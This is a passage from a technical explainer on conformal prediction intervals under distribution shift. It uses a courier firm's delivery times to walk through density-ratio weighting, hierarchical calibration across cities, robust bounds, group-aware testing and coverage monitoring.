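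Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wings, each with five inputs. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, used another quarter for calibration, and resampled the rest so that the distribution of two inputs shifted. The intervals had a constant width and were meant to cover 90% of outcomes. Over 5,000 repetitions, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. The method raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the exact weights, and to 91.0% with weights estimated by either logistic regression or a random forest.

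This test was fairly easy because there were only five inputs and the logarithm of the true ratio was a linear function of them, as logistic regression assumes. The random forest sometimes gave intervals that were much too long. In about 2% of cases it estimated the probability of the target data as exactly 1, which makes the ratio infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Such a limit keeps more intervals finite, but the coverage guarantee holds only for the true ratio.

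The fewer inputs the ratio depends on, the easier it is to estimate. If the second city has more rush-hour trips, but rush-hour trips there have the same mix of distances and other inputs as in the first city, the firm needs only the ratio for the hour. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that wants prediction intervals for its patients from another hospital's data. If the two hospitals' patients differ only in the proportion of men and women, the first hospital can report that proportion without revealing any patient's sex.

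The 2024 textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses the same construction for label shift, where the frequencies of the outcomes change but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not. The weights are again proportional to a likelihood ratio, this time for the outcomes.

### What the weighting costs in data

Weights make the correction depend mainly on the few source trips that resemble those in the second city. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

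$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i r(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i r(x_i)^2}$$

In the wing-noise test, coverage varied more between repetitions for weighted conformal prediction under the shift than for ordinary conformal prediction without it. When the ordinary method used only n̂ calibration points, its coverage varied almost as much as the weighted method's, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

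For m calibration points, the effective sample size is about m/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the average of (r(x) − 1)² over the source inputs and is zero if the inputs have not shifted.

| Shift | χ² | What 1,000 source trips are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rush-hour trips rise from 50% to 90% | 0.64 | 610 trips |
| Long trips rise from 5% to 60% | 6.4 | 136 trips |
| A kind of trip that makes up 10% of source trips becomes the only kind | 9 | 100 trips |

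Isaev and colleagues prove that this loss is sometimes unavoidable. They construct a problem like the one in the last row, where 90% of the source data give no information about the target data. For every method of choosing the correction from m calibration points, the worst-case average error in coverage is at least a constant times √((1 + χ²)/m). Weighted conformal prediction achieves this rate.

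The result describes how the error grows with the shift, but the constants in its upper and lower bounds are far apart. For 80% intervals with m = 1,000 and χ² = 9, the error is between 0.4 and 15 percentage points. With about 100 relevant trips, it would typically be about three percentage points. If the target data contain K kinds of input and each needs its own correction, the effective sample size for each kind is m/(K(1 + χ²)). With five kinds, the 1,000 source trips give an effective sample size of 20 for each kind.

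The lower bounds apply only to problems constructed to prove them. Isaev and colleagues prove an upper bound with the same leading factor for weighted conformalized quantile regression more generally. They assume that the firm knows the ratio exactly and that the ratio never exceeds a known limit, so the upper bound doesn't cover classifier errors, or target inputs that never occur in the source data.

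### Infinite intervals in the engineering benchmark

Lawal and colleagues included weighted conformalized quantile regression in their benchmark, with boosted trees for the quantiles and logistic regression for the density ratio. They count an infinite interval as an abstention and measure coverage only on the remaining cases, at a nominal level of 95%.

| Dataset | Effective sample size, soft shift | Abstention, soft shift | Coverage, soft shift | Abstention, hard shift | Coverage, hard shift |
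|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 100% | none answered |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
| Turbofan | 203 | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, coverage was close to 95% on every dataset except the yacht dataset. On the six datasets other than turbofan, weighting raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and coverage in the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%. Part of this gain may come from leaving out difficult cases, since the weighted figures exclude the 26% of cases with infinite intervals.

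Some of these intervals were infinite because there were too few calibration points, and a better classifier would not have made more of them finite. Lawal and colleagues knew the formula that had divided the six datasets, so they could also calculate the exact weights. With the exact weights, 28% of the intervals were infinite, compared with 26% for the estimated weights, and coverage on the rest was about the same. An ordinary 95% conformal interval needs at least 19 labels, but the yacht data had an effective sample size of seven.

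Under hard shift, 85% of intervals were infinite on average, and 98% were on the five datasets that required extrapolation. An infinite interval is appropriate when extrapolating, since the source data contain no outcomes for such inputs. The effective sample size would not have revealed the problem, because it depends only on the weights of the calibration points. It was 86 for the ships under hard shift, yet every interval was infinite because each new case outweighed the calibration data. A user should therefore also check each new case's share of the total weight.

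An interval can be finite even when the source data contain no similar cases. The source data contain no concrete older than 28 days, so the true density ratio for such concrete is infinite, and every finite interval for it came from a classifier that underestimated the ratio. About eight target cases in each run (3%) had such intervals, which covered only 67% of outcomes. It is safer to check first whether a new input lies inside the range of the source data, and to use the weights only if it does.

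For a trip without a finite interval, the firm could quote a deliberately long delivery time, ask an experienced dispatcher, or time a few such trips before accepting more. If most trips in the second city get infinite intervals, timing a few is probably the cheapest option.

### Changes that the inputs don't show

When the city closes a bridge, the classifier can't distinguish old orders from new ones, so it gives them all nearly the same weight. The interval stays at about [7.44, 12.56] and still covers only 41% of the affected trips.

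No classifier would help, because the new orders look the same whether the bridge is open or closed. Weights change how much each old trip time counts, but all the old times come from before the closure.

In the benchmark, the turbofan and air-quality data have a conditional shift. The intervals were finite for 63% of turbofan cases and covered 97% of the outcomes in those cases. For air quality, the figures were 32% and 95%. These results are good, but they are weak evidence of coverage under other conditional shifts, because the method does not adjust for such shifts.

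### Treating each past dataset as one case

Suppose the firm has already opened in several cities and wants intervals for the next one before timing any trips there. Trips in the same city resemble each other, so a trip in a new city isn't exchangeable with the firm's past trips. Ordinary conformal prediction on the pooled past trips therefore doesn't guarantee coverage in the new city.

Lawal and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring such groups in the turbofan data, which contain many readings from each engine. They tested on new engines with the same type of fault as the source data. When they calibrated constant-width intervals on whole engines kept out of training, coverage was 96%. When they drew the calibration readings at random, so that the model had trained on other readings from the same engines, coverage fell to 90% overall and from 90% to 78% in the worst subgroup. The intervals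 were also about a quarter narrower, which made them look better.

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) gives the simplest solution. The firm picks one trip at random from each past city and calculates its score with a network trained on other cities. If the new city is exchangeable with the past ones, a trip there is exchangeable with the sampled trips, so ordinary conformal prediction works with one score per city.

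The minimum numbers of labels for conformal prediction therefore apply to cities: four for an 80% interval, nine for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval. With nine past cities, for example, the new trip's score has a 10% chance of exceeding all nine past scores, so the highest of them gives a 90% interval. (The theorem by Dunn and colleagues requires ten cities at the 90% level, because their rule also keeps values exactly on the borderline.)

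Timing more trips in the same cities doesn't reduce these numbers. The cities used to train the network don't count towards them either, because its errors there are usually too small.

### Using all the past trips

Using only one trip per city wastes most of the data, and the result depends on which trips the firm draws. In a simulation with 100 groups, Dunn and colleagues repeated the draw 1,000 times on the same data, and the lower end of a 90% interval varied between −3.7 and −1.2.

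Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use every trip but give each city the same total weight. With K calibration cities, and N_k trips in city k, each trip in that city gets the share

$$\frac{1}{(K + 1)\,N_k}$$

and a score of infinity gets the remaining 1/(K + 1). The correction is again the lowest score at which the shares reach 1 − α. If the new city is exchangeable with the past ones and scores don't tie, coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 2/(K + 1).

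Their simulation compares several methods for 80% intervals. The first two columns of results are for ten calibration groups with two observations each, and the last two are for 50 groups with five each.

| Method | Coverage, 10 groups | Width, 10 groups | Coverage, 50 groups | Width, 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores, equal weight per group | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| One random score per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |
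| All scores, without the infinite one | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| A 90% bound in each group, then a 90% bound across groups | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |

With 50 groups, equal weighting is the best choice, since it has the guarantee and doesn't depend on a random draw. With few groups, it can be very conservative. With nine cities, the minimum for a 90% interval, the shares reach 90% only at the highest score of any trip in any city. A single delivery that a driver forgot to log would then make every interval uselessly wide. Using one random trip per city avoids most of this problem but makes the result depend on which trips are drawn.

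In the earlier example, where the cities' means vary around 10 minutes with a standard deviation of 3, the ideal 80% interval for an unknown city is 10 ± 4.62 minutes. If the firm had many trips per city and weighted the cities equally, its interval would typically be about ±5.7 minutes with nine calibration cities, ±5.1 with 19 and ±4.7 with 99.

The guarantee holds only on average across cities. The interval 10 ± 4.62 minutes covers 98% of trips in a city where the mean is 10 minutes, but only 25% in a city where the mean is 16. The firm can't tell which kind of city it has entered until it times some trips there.

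The new city must also come from the same population as the past ones. If the firm first expanded to small, flat cities and now opens in a large, hilly one, the past scores are probably too low. They are probably also too low if the firm chose the past cities because trips there looked easy to predict, and has since run out of such cities. Weighting the cities by a density ratio could correct for a known difference in size, but a ratio estimated from ten or twenty cities would be very uncertain.

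### Adding a few labels from the new dataset

Past datasets are also useful when the firm has a few labels from the new one, but too few for ordinary conformal prediction. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, use past datasets to learn how to predict from a few labels and how large the errors will be. For the firm, their method would have four steps:

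1. Use some of the past cities to train a model that adapts to a city from k timed trips.
2. On the same cities, train a second network that takes the k trips and predicts the (1 − α) quantile of the model's scores in that city.
3. On other past cities, find the smallest amount λ that has to be added to these predicted quantiles to give the right average coverage.
4. In the new city, predict the quantile from its k timed trips and add λ.

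If F_i is the distribution function of the scores in calibration city i, and q̂_i is the quantile predicted for it, the third step finds the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{1}{K + 1}\sum_{i=1}^K F_i(\hat q_i + \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This is the equal-weight method from above, applied to each score minus its city's predicted quantile. It therefore needs at least nine calibration cities for a 90% guarantee, and the guarantee is again an average over cities. The advantage is that the interval can be narrow in a predictable city and wide in an unpredictable one.

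Fisch and colleagues tested this on 296 datasets, each from one laboratory test of how active molecules are against a particular target. For each new dataset, 16 labelled molecules were available. The comparison method uses a model that learned from the other datasets, but applies conformal prediction only to those 16 labels.

| Nominal level | Coverage, 16 labels alone | Width, 16 labels alone | Coverage, with past datasets | Width, with past datasets |
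|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | Infinite | 97% | 3.44 |
| 90% | 94% | 3.28 | 92% | 2.62 |
| 80% | 82% | 2.08 | 82% | 1.95 |
| 70% | 71% | 1.59 | 72% | 1.56 |

With 16 labels, only the method that uses past datasets gives finite intervals at the 95% level, because without those datasets at least 19 labels are needed. At the 70% level, the past datasets make almost no difference. Fisch and colleagues used 208 of the 296 datasets for training and 44 for choosing settings, and most firms operate in far fewer cities than that.

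### Bounds for a limited unknown shift

With data from only two or three cities, the firm can't treat each city as one score, but it can still ask how much coverage it would lose if the new city were only slightly different. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) answer this in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

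They give each calibration point a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which the user must choose without looking at the data. If the points are independent and d_i is the distance between the distribution of the ith score and that of the new score, the loss of coverage is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(2d_i - d_i^2)}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the firm has 200 timed trips from a city at a distance of 0.05 from the new one and 200 from a city at a distance of 0.30. With equal weights, the bound on the loss of coverage is 30 percentage points, so 80% intervals are guaranteed to cover at least 50% of trips. Reducing the weight of the second city's trips to 0.1 raises the guaranteed coverage to 67%. Leaving out those trips raises it to 70%, but with half as many labels, coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

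Unlike density ratios, which correct a known shift, these weights reduce the influence of data that the user trusts less, such as older observations. If the data are exchangeable after all, the guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage still holds, whereas wrongly estimated density ratios can lower coverage even then. On Australian electricity data that changed over time, ordinary 90% intervals covered far too few outcomes for a long period, while the coverage of Barber and colleagues' intervals stayed close to 90%. However, new outcomes keep arriving in that setting. A firm without trip times from the new city can't estimate the distances, so it has to assume them.

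The distances between scores can be much smaller than those between whole datasets. If the second city has different street names but the network ignores street names, that difference doesn't change the scores. The bound also has to allow for the worst possible difference of a given size, so the actual loss of coverage is often smaller than the bound.

### The price in width

Robust conformal methods assume a limit on the shift and widen the intervals enough to keep the intended coverage in the worst case. If all the calibration data come from one source and the distance between source and target scores is at most ε, coverage falls by at most ε. The firm can therefore calibrate its 80% intervals to cover a share of 0.8 + ε of source trips.

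The firm can instead assume that no range of scores is more than Γ times as common in the new city as in the calibration data. The miss rate can then grow at most Γ-fold, so the firm should calibrate for a miss rate of α/Γ. The table shows how conservative each limit makes the intervals in the running example, with many calibration trips.

| Limit on the distance ε | Limit on the ratio Γ | Source coverage needed | Interval | Extra width |
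|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 10 ± 2.56 | None |
| 0.05 | 1.33 | 85% | 10 ± 2.88 | 12% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 90% | 10 ± 3.29 | 28% |
| 0.15 | 4 | 95% | 10 ± 3.92 | 53% |
| 0.19 | 20 | 99% | 10 ± 5.15 | 101% |

The firm gets wider intervals even if the new city turns out to be the same as the old one. For 80% intervals, only an infinite interval has the guarantee once the limit ε reaches 0.20, and for 95% intervals the threshold is 0.05. Many realistic shifts are larger. When the mean trip time rises from 10 to 12 minutes, the coverage of the 80% interval falls by 20 percentage points, so the distance must be at least 0.20.

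The limit on the ratio is more practical because it always allows a finite interval if there are enough labels. With Γ = 4, the interval 10 ± 3.92 would cover 83% of trips in the city with a mean of 12 minutes. If the mean were 15 minutes, which breaks the assumed limit, the interval would cover only 29% of trips.

A firm with data from a few past cities can base the limit on experience by calibrating on each city in turn and measuring how much the miss rate rises in the others. If the worst increase was from 20% to 50%, the smallest limit consistent with those cities is Γ = 2.5. The next city could still exceed this limit, but using past cities is better than choosing a limit only because the intervals look acceptably narrow.

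## Testing the intervals before and during use

Each correction for a new dataset depends on an assumption about how that dataset differs from the old ones. Before accepting a set of intervals, the firm should therefore test them on data for which the assumption could fail. The procedure has five steps:

1. State where and when the firm will use the intervals, and the lowest coverage it would accept there.
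2. Hold out test data that differ from the training data in the same way as the new data will.
3. Fix the rule for acceptance, and check that there are enough test data to apply it.
4. Compare the intervals with a simple baseline, and report the results by dataset and subgroup.
5. If the intervals pass, keep measuring their coverage in use.

### Choosing what to hold out

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that test data should relate to the training data as the data in actual use will. For the courier firm, this means:

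| Intended use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| More trips by the same drivers in the same city and season | Random trips |
| Trips by new drivers | All trips of some drivers |
| Trips in a new city | All trips in some cities |
| Trips next winter | A later period that includes a winter |

Saeb and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the smartphone sensors of 30 people. When they split the records randomly into training and test sets, its error rate was 2%. When they tested it on people who weren't in the training data, the error rate was 27% after training on one person and about 7% after training on 29. A person's records resemble each other, so with a random split the classifier can score well by recognising the person. Saeb and colleagues also reviewed studies that predicted clinical outcomes from such sensors, and almost half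 had split their data this way.

Calibration data need the same separation. The earlier turbofan example showed this for constant-width intervals, and Lawal and colleagues found the same with three other methods. The table compares 95% intervals calibrated on whole engines with those calibrated on random rows. Both were tested on new engines, without a shift. The worst band is the range of remaining engine life with the lowest coverage. Widths are percentages of the outcome's range.

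| Method | Coverage, whole engines | Coverage, random rows | Worst band, whole engines | Worst band, random rows | Width, whole engines | Width, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-width conformal | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% | 66% | 50% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% | 54% | 48% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% | 74% | 52% |
| Weighted conformalized quantile regression | 95% | 94% | 86% | 81% | 54% | 49% |

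Before rounding, calibrating on random rows reduced coverage by 2 to 6 percentage points, and by up to 12 in the worst band. It also made the intervals 10% to 30% narrower. A test on random rows would not have revealed the problem. The model had trained on other readings from the same engines, so its errors on the test rows would also have been too small.

### How precise a coverage estimate is

If n test points are independent and the true coverage is c, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(c(1 − c)/n). For 200 points and 90% coverage, this is 2.1 percentage points.

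Trips in one city aren't independent, because a city where trips take longer than predicted produces many misses at once. Suppose the test data contain K datasets with m points each, and misses in the same dataset have a correlation of ρ. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{Km}\,\big(1 + \rho(m-1)\big)}$$

The factor 1 + ρ(m − 1) is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses to plan experiments on whole seminar groups. For ten datasets of m = 20 points and a correlation of ρ = 0.2, it is 4.8, so the 200 points provide about as much information as 42 independent ones.

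| Test data | Standard error at 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| 200 independent points | 2.1 points |
| 40 datasets of 5 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 datasets of 20 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 datasets of 100 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 datasets of unlimited size | 4.2 points |

A correlation of 0.2 is at the upper end of the usual range in educational research, but correlations can be higher elsewhere. In the earlier example where the cities' means vary with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, misses of the ideal 80% interval for an unknown city have a correlation of 0.33.

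The firm doesn't need to know the correlation. If the datasets are equally large, it can calculate the coverage in each one and divide the standard deviation of the results by √K. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such groups when a language model answers several questions about the same text. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of lines from just over a hundred software projects. Allowing for correlation within projects made its confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and one effect with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was no longer significant.

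Coverage on the next dataset can be far from the average, even when the average is known precisely. If average coverage is 90% and the within-dataset correlation is 0.2, coverage has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across datasets. If coverage also follows a beta distribution, it is below 80% on 17% of datasets.

The firm can rank datasets by their measured coverage without assuming a distribution. If a new dataset is exchangeable with K test datasets of the same size, the chance that its measured coverage is lower than in all of them is at most 1/(K + 1), which is 9% for ten test datasets and 5% for 19. Collecting more trips per city doesn't lower this bound, so the number of cities limits how confident the firm can be about the next city.

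Independent observations can leave doubt too, so bank regulators use three zones instead of two. The Basel rules, which the BIS (Bank for International Settlements) publishes, count how many of 250 outcomes fall outside a model's 99% bound. Up to four of these exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone and ten or more in the red zone, which carries the highest capital requirement. The BIS calculates that an accurate model has exactly five exceptions in 6.7% of samples. By the same binomial calculation, an accurate model has five or more exceptions in 11% of samples, and a model with twice the intended miss rate is still in the green zone in 44% of samples.

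### What to report

| Result | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Coverage in each dataset and in subgroups chosen in advance | A good average can hide a failure |
| Misses below and above the interval, separately | Misses on one side call for moving the interval, not just widening it |
| Average width | Very wide intervals can have good coverage but no use |
| Interval score | It combines width and misses, and so allows a comparison of methods on the same data |
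| Share of abstentions | Coverage on the remaining cases excludes the hardest ones |
| The same results for a simple baseline | A network that can't beat it isn't worth its complexity |

A suitable baseline is a linear model with constant-width conformal intervals, calibrated on the same data as the network.

The rank correlation between interval width and the absolute error of the point prediction is also useful to report. Under hard shift in the engineering benchmark, the median correlation was 0.65 for the ensemble of networks, even though its coverage was only 60%. The ensemble's intervals were too narrow but tended to be wider where the errors were larger, so rescaling them with a few target labels might have worked. For the tree-based quantile methods, the correlation was only about 0.22, and rescaling can't make such widths informative.

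### Monitoring coverage in use

Until outcomes arrive, the firm can check only the inputs and predictions, looking for problems such as missing values, changed units and distances outside the source range. *Phorecaster365* (2026) presents a design for a sales forecasting system that measures accuracy only once the sales figures are final, because incomplete figures can make the forecasts look better than they are. The courier firm has a similar problem if it calculates coverage at noon from the trips completed so far. The slowest trips are still under way, so the firm counts too few trips that exceed the upper limit of their interval. It should wait until all trips from a given period have finished.

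The simplest way to monitor the intervals is to track what fraction of recent outcomes they cover. Suppose the firm uses 90% intervals, which are [6.71, 13.29] in the running example. Their coverage falls to 80% if the mean trip time rises by about a minute and a half. Volkov and colleagues suggest 85% as one possible alarm threshold but don't establish its false-alarm rate. If the firm checks each block of 100 independent outcomes, the coverage of correct intervals falls below 85% in 4% of blocks, or one false alarm per 2,500 outcomes on average. After a drop to 80%, each block has an 87% chance of raising the alarm, so detection takes about 115 outcomes on average if the drop coincides with the start of a block. Checking a rolling window after every trip can detect the drop sooner but also raises more false alarms.

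A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart uses the same outcomes more efficiently. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes its use for monitoring surgeons. Each outcome adds the logarithm of its probability after the drop divided by its probability before. This is log(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 for a miss and log(0.8/0.9) = −0.118 for a hit, a ratio of about 6 to −1. The firm can therefore keep a simple running total:

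1. Start at zero.
2. Add 6 for every miss and subtract 1 for every hit, but never go below zero.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 38.

If outcomes are independent, this takes 80 outcomes on average to detect a drop in coverage from 90% to 80%, and raises a false alarm about once per 2,400 outcomes. A firm that times 20 trips a day would notice the drop in about four days. For a monthly forecast, 80 outcomes take almost seven years, so monitoring can't replace testing before use. Correlated misses, for example during a week of snow, cause more false alarms.

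Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary significance test repeated daily at the 5% level will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year. Farran's alternative, PITMonitor, has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided that outcomes are independent and calibration is stable. It records the quantile level at which each outcome falls and accumulates evidence that the distribution of these levels has changed.

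In simulations, PITMonitor detected an abrupt change after 77 outcomes on average, a gradual one after 189, and one that at first affected only part of the input range after 1,919. ADWIN, an older detector without such a guarantee, needed 27, 27 and 115 outcomes for the same three changes. PITMonitor detects only changes, so it raises no alarm if the intervals were equally wrong from the first trip. For a new city, it makes more sense to test whether the miss rate exceeds a tolerable limit. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) develops sequential tests of this kind, which don't raise an alarm for harmless shifts.

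### Why input alarms are not enough

Many monitoring systems raise an alarm when the distribution of the inputs changes. These systems can't detect a pure conditional shift, such as the closed bridge. Any statistic calculated only from the inputs keeps the same distribution if the inputs do, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested such an alarm on simulated data. A classifier that compared old and new inputs detected a covariate shift after 1,000 points but missed every change in how the outcome depended on the inputs. Oda's method, which also uses outcomes, detected those changes after about 1,300 points. Delaying the outcomes by 1,000 or 2,000 points delayed detection by exactly the same amount.

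Input alarms can also go off when nothing has changed. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of unchanged data. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index, a common measure that compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it raised an alarm on fewer than two. An input alarm is a reason to investigate, but the lack of one is not evidence that the intervals still work.

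### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the firm operates in 30 cities and wants 90% intervals for a 31st before it has timed any trips there. It would accept coverage as low as 80% in that city, but wants at most a 10% chance that coverage falls below that.

The firm randomly chooses ten of its 30 cities for the test, then trains and calibrates the network on the other 20. To pass, coverage must exceed 80% in every test city, and the interval score must be better than the baseline's. If all ten cities pass, the chance that the next city does worse than all of them is at most 1/11, or about 9%.

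The firm then checks how many trips it needs from each city. With 20 trips per city, intervals with 90% true coverage in every city would still fail the test in at least one city 76% of the time by chance. With 100 trips per city, this happens 2% of the time, so the firm uses 100.

The network beats the baseline. Coverage is between 88% and 96% in nine cities but 71% in the tenth, which is hilly. The average is 89.9%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so the intervals would have passed a test of the average alone, but they fail under the firm's rule. In the hilly city, 28 of the 29 values outside the intervals are above them and the widths are normal, which suggests a conditional shift caused by an unrecorded variable. The firm shouldn't simply drop this city from the test, because the 31st city may be hilly too.

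Instead, it widens the intervals with a method from *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). For each test city, the firm finds how many minutes it must add at each end to cover 81 of the 100 trips, the number that the conformal formula requires for 80% coverage. It then applies the largest of the ten corrections to every trip. If the new city is exchangeable with the test cities, there is at least a 90% probability that the intervals will cover at least 80% of its trips. The largest correction is about 0.6 minutes, for the hilly city. It turns [6.71, 13.29] into [6.1, 13.9], which is about 18% wider.

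The firm accepts the widened intervals, but it can claim only this guarantee, not 90% coverage in the new city. It can't test the intervals again on the same ten cities, because those cities determined the correction. If the 31st city is unlike the others, for example because couriers there use boats, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the firm should time some trips there before using the intervals.

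After opening in the new city, the firm updates the running total with every trip and can use the first few trip times to improve the intervals. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines such early labels with data from past groups and still guarantees the nominal coverage on average. If the widened intervals cover only 70% of trips in the new city, the total reaches 38 after about 35 trips, and the firm then has enough local labels for a first conformal correction.
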